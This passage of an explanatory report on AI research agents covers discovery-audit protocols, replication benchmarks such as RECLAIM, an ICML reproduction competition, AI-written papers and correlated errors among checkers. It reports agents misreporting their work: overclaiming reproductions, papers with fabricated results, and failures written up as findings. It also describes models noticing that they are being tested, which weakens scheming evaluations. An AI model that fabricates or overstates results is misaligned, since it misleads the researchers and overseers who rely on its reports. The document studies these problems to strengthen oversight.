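Vaccaro didn't test whether the template improves results. The supporting evidence comes from the social sciences, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. That fits with less selective reporting, although researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways. Preregistration also can't fix a bad plan, such as one in which an agent commits to a weak baseline.

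### Auditing a discovery

The *Discovery Certification Protocol*, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose, combines a registered plan with tests of where a result came from. It has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the agent's final result on sealed data and check that it beats a baseline by a margin fixed in advance.
2. Fresh copies of the agent get the same starting information, tools and budget, but no new measurements and no record of the first agent's work. If any copy matches the result, the original experiments weren't necessary to reach it.
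3. More copies continue from a saved point in the research. Some get true experimental results and others get uninformative replies, to show whether the feedback helped.

In two audits on real data, an agent had to work out how four choices in a data analysis affected its accuracy. In each audit, the agent started with two of the 16 possible scores, measured eight more and predicted the other six. Its results scored 0.77 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect. None of the 96 fresh copies of the agent in either audit matched those results without measurements, and the best copies scored 0.46 and 0.42. If each copy had a 4.7% chance of matching them, 96 straight failures would happen only 1% of the time, so the true chance is probably below 4.7%.

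This stage was easy to pass because the evaluator put the eight measured scores into the first agent's answer, while the copies had to guess them. The third stage was more informative. Copies that could take measurements reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts in one audit and 16 of 30 in the other. The original results were genuine, but in the first audit a typical attempt would have done worse. Anyone who plans to use the agent again needs to know this, and retesting the finished result would never reveal it. It remains unclear from the audits whether feedback helped, partly because of technical problems and wide margins of error.

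The protocol can be cheap. Two other audits, one on speeding up a database and one on a simulated chemical process, passed all three stages in 504 and 419 agent sessions, at a cost of about $61 and $54. In language model research, the second stage would stay fairly cheap because its copies run no new experiments, but the third would not, since half of its copies need real results. Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves, and no independent body has issued a certificate.

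### Whether agents will spend compute on care

Every rerun uses compute that could have tested another idea. Jain and Linares openly accept this tradeoff. Their agent ran 57 experiments on one task and 23 on the other, whereas large automated searches run thousands.

Careful testing isn't always a sacrifice, though. In the earlier example, the methods' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the seed noise is 1 point. An agent with 150 training runs can expect the following results.

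| How the agent spends 150 runs | Apparent gain of the winner | Real gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 150 methods, one seed each | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 methods, five seeds each | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 methods, 15 seeds each | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The middle plan finds the best method, although it tries only a fifth as many ideas. If the true effects were four times larger, trying all 150 methods once would be better, with a real gain of 4.7 points against 4.0. Repeats help most when gains are small compared with the noise.

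An agent rewarded for its apparent gain will choose the first plan in either case. Agent designers have similar incentives when they compete on the best score within a fixed budget. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), for example, studies how to stop agents from getting stuck on one line of ideas. Its method starts four agents, continues from the highest-scoring result, and branches again after a third and two-thirds of the budget. The paper ran the whole procedure five times on each task and gave the rival strategies the same total budget. This is a careful comparison of search strategies, but it doesn't make the agents assess their own results any more carefully.

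Experiments that need fewer resources won't change this by themselves, because an agent can use the savings to test more methods instead of running more seeds. Telling the agent to be rigorous may not be enough either. In the experiments on economics-style data, most agents corrected for the number of tests they had run but still put the uncorrected result first.

A developer could instead wait until the search is over and reward the agent for how its chosen method performs on fresh seeds. An agent that learned to maximise this reward would choose the middle plan in the table because it produces the largest real gain. The agent would still have no reason to strengthen a weak baseline or question a faulty benchmark, so someone else would have to control the baseline and the benchmark.

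## Whether agents can check research, including their own

A developer could have a second agent question the baselines and benchmarks that the first one used. The most direct check is for the second agent to repeat an experiment and see whether it gets the same result. People rarely have time for this, so many claims stay unchecked. If agents could replicate results cheaply and reliably, they could check many of those claims in both capabilities and alignment research.

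### One result from each of 100 papers

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they picked the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the central claim. Before any agent started, they set a target number, a tolerance and a computing budget. For example, for a paper on tuning image models, the agent had to run an experiment itself and reach about 79.4% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs.

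Each of four agents tried each paper once, using the paper and whatever its authors had released.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Share it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% to 27% could easily be chance, but its fall to 12% on papers without code is probably too large to be. Edward Raff, who also worked without the original code, reproduced 64% of the papers he tried. His papers were older, though, and Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have people attempt their 100 papers for comparison.

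The other two agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available may well do better.

Most of the failed attempts would not have succeeded with more computing time. The average failed attempt used 29% of its budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, 96 hours on an H100 (a processor for training AI), the agents used 6.2% of the time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without comparing any part of it with a number in the paper. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. The successful agents mostly ran the authors' program. When they had to rebuild something, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it.

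In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the target. The miss may be due to a subtle mistake by the agent, the random seed, the hardware, or an error in the paper. People replicate papers largely to find out whether the paper is wrong, but a single run can't distinguish that from the other causes. Running more seeds would help, and the average failed attempt had more than two-thirds of its budget left to do so.

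A failed replication by an agent like these is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose that 70% of published results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. If it succeeds, the chance that the result is sound rises from 70% to 95%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 59%. For papers without code, where the agent might reproduce 15% of the sound results, a failure lowers the chance only from 70% to 68%.

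For these figures, a separate grader decided whether the replication succeeded. In RECLAIM, the grader was Claude Sonnet 5, which traced each reported number to the run that produced it and gave zero for numbers copied from the paper. Human graders who couldn't see its scores largely agreed with it about which attempts had succeeded.

The agents' own verdicts were much worse. They claimed 128 reproductions, and even the most generous matching of claims to the auditor's confirmed results leaves at least 63 claims unconfirmed. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions when the auditor confirmed only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

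Training could make agents better at replicating research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) used an automated judge to reward Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, for replicating papers well. Faraday then outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks kept out of its training. The judge's verdicts agreed with people's, but an agent trained against a judge may also learn what the judge overlooks.

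Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report an even better record. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of their work, agents made twelve attempts on four papers and matched all 158 of their targets. An agent could finish only when its files contained evidence for every target, even if it claimed success in its final message. This is a sensible safeguard, but the targets for the same paper differed between attempts, and an agent that helps choose its targets has an easier task than one given targets by someone else.

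### Two thousand papers in nineteen days

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes the largest trial so far, a public competition in summer 2026. The company, which hosts AI models, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML 2026, another leading conference. Each attempt produced a public logbook, which an AI judge graded.

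According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). At least one claim was false or disputed in 23% of the papers.

That 23% is not a failure rate for ICML papers, because wrong rejections alone could produce it. The organisers had extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If agents tested 16 claims in each of a set of sound papers and wrongly rejected 1.6% of the claims, they would report at least one "false" claim in 23% of the papers. Some of the reported falsifications did turn out to be wrong, and according to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every one.

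The agents also found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code minimised a different loss from the one in its theory. Authors confirmed several of these errors and began correcting them. Few conference reviewers would have had time to look for such errors.

For 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results. A comment on a post by ProCreations, who was second in the competition, gives an example. One mathematical claim covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. An agent tested exactly 2/3 at 60 network sizes and found that the claim fails there. Another agent tested four smaller values at three network sizes, attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and reported that the claim holds. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion.

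The commenter counted 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked both verified and falsified. This is an informal count by an unnamed person, but the number of papers is close to the 242 in the summary. A single model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook. If that model tends to accept tests that avoid the difficult case, that bias affects thousands of verdicts, and adding more logbooks won't remove it.

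### Papers that agents write themselves

An agent's own paper should be easier to check in one respect, because the agent can leave a complete record of what it did, but developers often don't publish that record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without those seeds or records, reviewers have to rely heavily on the paper.

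Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) show in *MLReplicate* how unreliable AI review can be. They gave six AI systems outlines of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025, and the systems wrote 45 papers from them. Three AI reviewers read the 37 that were long enough to review, and the automated process accepted ten. Three people then reviewed each of the ten, and 59% of their reviews found fabricated or unsupported claims.

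The human reviewers probably missed some fabrication too. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so it must have invented any new experimental results in them. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers found fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share among the four systems with accepted papers. A reader can't tell from a plausible table of results whether anyone ran the experiment.

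Gaddipati and colleagues also compared the human ratings with those of the AI reviewers and found a correlation of 0.29 between the overall ratings, but with ten papers the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. People saw only papers that the AI reviewers had accepted, so the comparison leaves out any agreement about bad papers. The systems ran on old or small models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may invent less.

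Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a newer model on harder work. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One paper, by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model has learned from. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

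The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and showed no sign of hiding or misreporting results. But they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped their ambitious ideas within hours, and written up the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

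This statistical mistake is almost the opposite of the one agents made in the economics-style trials, where they searched until they had a significant result. Suppose a method really improves a score by 1 point and the noise between seeds has a standard deviation of 1 point. With two seeds per method, an ordinary test will detect the gain only about 17% of the time, even if the researchers already know the noise level. Someone who gave the method a 50% chance of working should still give it about 47% after the test finds nothing, so an agent that drops the idea at this point does so on almost no evidence.

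The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

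The AI reviewer may therefore be better at judging research than the agents were at doing it, and developers could use a good judge to train better agents. But there were only two papers, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ways of answering the same questions. This could have lowered the scores, although the faults they describe seem too basic for it to have changed the verdicts.

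### Errors that a second agent shares

A second test adds little if it has the same flaw as the first, and a copy of an agent is likely to share many of that agent's flaws. Suppose that 20% of an agent's claims are wrong. An independent checker approves 90% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 2.7% of the claims it approves are wrong. A copy of the agent also approves 90% of the correct claims, but it approves 70% of the wrong ones, so 16% of the claims it approves are wrong.

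Having many copies check the claim doesn't help much either. Suppose *n* studies each estimate the same quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have correlation *r*. The average of the *n* estimates then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent studies would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent studies that would be equally informative:

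*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 20 studies and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about three.

| Number of studies | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the agents' studies have a correlation of *r*, they count as at most 1/*r* independent studies, however many there are. A developer who treats 100 studies with a correlation of 0.3 as independent will think the evidence is about 30 times stronger than it is.

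The best remedy for correlated errors is to use checkers built on different developers' models. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.6 between agents built on the same model and 0.1 between agents from different developers. Twenty checks by copies of one model are then equivalent to 1.6 independent checks, while one check from each of two developers is equivalent to 1.8. RECLAIM had some of this variety because a Claude model audited agents built on other developers' models, but in Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, Claude models monitored other Claude models.

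These correlations are invented, and none of the experiments described here measured them for research agents. But Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's, because agents built on one model share its weights and training. Human researchers have at least had different teachers and careers. Agents trained with the same *reward model*, a model that scores outputs during training, also inherit its biases.

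The formula considers only pairs of studies, so it can also make the evidence look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Suppose, for example, that three safety tests each miss a dangerous model half the time. The first two are independent, and the third misses the model exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it. Any two of the tests are then uncorrelated, so the formula counts them as three independent tests. But all three miss the model 25% of the time, twice as often as three independent tests would.

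### Errors that people miss

People could do the independent check, since they should be less likely than a second agent to make the same errors as the first. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors are also harder for people to find.

Agents make mistakes a person would rarely make, and reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might test whether a model is scheming with a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it knows what is being tested, and its good behaviour is only weak evidence that it isn't scheming. Renaming the file would take seconds, but a reviewer checking the statistics might never look at the name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they can detect a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

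Training on human approval makes this worse. When a reviewer catches an error, the agent gets a lower reward and learns to avoid that kind of error. When the reviewer misses one, the agent keeps its reward. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 100 of these errors and miss the other 100. If training removes 90% of the easily caught errors and 10% of the others, 100 errors remain, of which reviewers find 18 and miss 82. The number of errors found has fallen by 82%, but the number missed has fallen by only 18%, so measuring progress by the errors reviewers find would overstate the improvement.

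Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may hurry. People who work with automated systems already tend to trust them too much. Eventually, some arguments about very capable systems may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

The damage may spread if agents also design the measurements. People invented the performance-gap measure that Anthropic's agents tried to maximise, and other people have had years to criticise it. If an agent invents a measure with a subtle flaw and other agents optimise for it, every later result inherits the flaw, and replicating those results would reproduce it.

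### Which field gains more

Automated checking should help empirical research in both fields, at least where the experiments are small. RECLAIM's attempts cost only about $12 each.

The fields differ more in what happens to the errors the agents miss. Suppose agents in each field make 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong. As before, a copy of the agent that made the claims catches 30% of the wrong ones, and an independent checker catches 90%. In capabilities research, larger training runs and use by customers later expose 80% of the remaining errors. In alignment research, the claims in this example are about dangerous systems, and no safe test exposes any of the remaining errors.

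| Who checks the claims | Capabilities errors left | Alignment errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 200 |
| A copy of the agent | 28 | 140 |
| An independent checker | 4 | 20 |

In this example, alignment research gains more from either kind of check. Even the copy removes 60 alignment errors that nothing else would have caught, compared with 12 in capabilities research. But a checker that shares the author's mistakes also does more harm in alignment research, where using a copy instead of an independent checker leaves 120 more errors, compared with 24 more in capabilities research.

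Those 120 errors do the most harm if the developer doesn't know about them. If both checkers approve every correct claim, a developer who believes the copy is as good as the independent checker will expect about 2% of the approved alignment claims to be wrong, when 15% actually are. The developer might then release a system it would otherwise have held back.

The developer might also drop its human reviewers. If they would have caught half of the 200 errors, replacing them with copies of the agent raises the number of remaining errors from 100 to 140. Using both would reduce it to 70, provided that people and agents miss different errors. Automated checking therefore clearly helps alignment research when it adds to human review, but it could easily do harm as a replacement.

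Some alignment claims are unlike the ones in the table. If a paper falsely claims that a training method makes today's chatbots less sycophantic, users and other researchers have a good chance of finding out. For that kind of work, the two fields should gain about equally.

### More time for hard judgements

The optimistic answer to Bowkis and colleagues is that agents can do the tedious part of checking, which leaves people more time for the questions that agents judge badly. The best evidence for this comes from *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues. Their agent, AuditOwl, compared the claims in 100 randomly chosen papers with the papers' code. It could retrieve code for 87 of them, and in those it found 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or mismatches between the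 paper's description and the program's behavior, but some were bugs or serious faults of method.

Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged only two incorrect. Another ten were correct but trivial. Each finding points to a place in the paper and the code, so a person can check it quickly. Suppose a reviewer needs two working days to read an unfamiliar program but only ten minutes to check each finding. A paper with seven findings then takes 70 minutes, so the reviewer can check about fourteen times as many papers.

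This is a real gain, but the researchers measured how often AuditOwl's findings were wrong, not how many faults it missed, so a clean report doesn't show that a paper is sound. And if agents also write fourteen times as many papers, reviewers will have no more time than before.

Somebody will therefore have to decide which work people read. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select the most important papers, but the safety assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of what is important. They suggest instead that agents could carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the more accurate its predictions, the better the new studies summarise the research. People could then examine this smaller amount of work closely. If all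 the original papers share a mistake, however, the new studies could repeat it, and the second agent would predict the wrong conclusions just as well.

The competition to reproduce ICML papers gives some idea of how people would use the time. According to the summary of Abid's post, people were still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour that appears only in long runs, and assess results that numbers don't capture. Safety assessments depend heavily on all three tasks.

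Researchers can test whether people are good enough at this work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. By comparing ways of reviewing the papers, researchers could learn which errors agents catch, which people catch, and which both miss.
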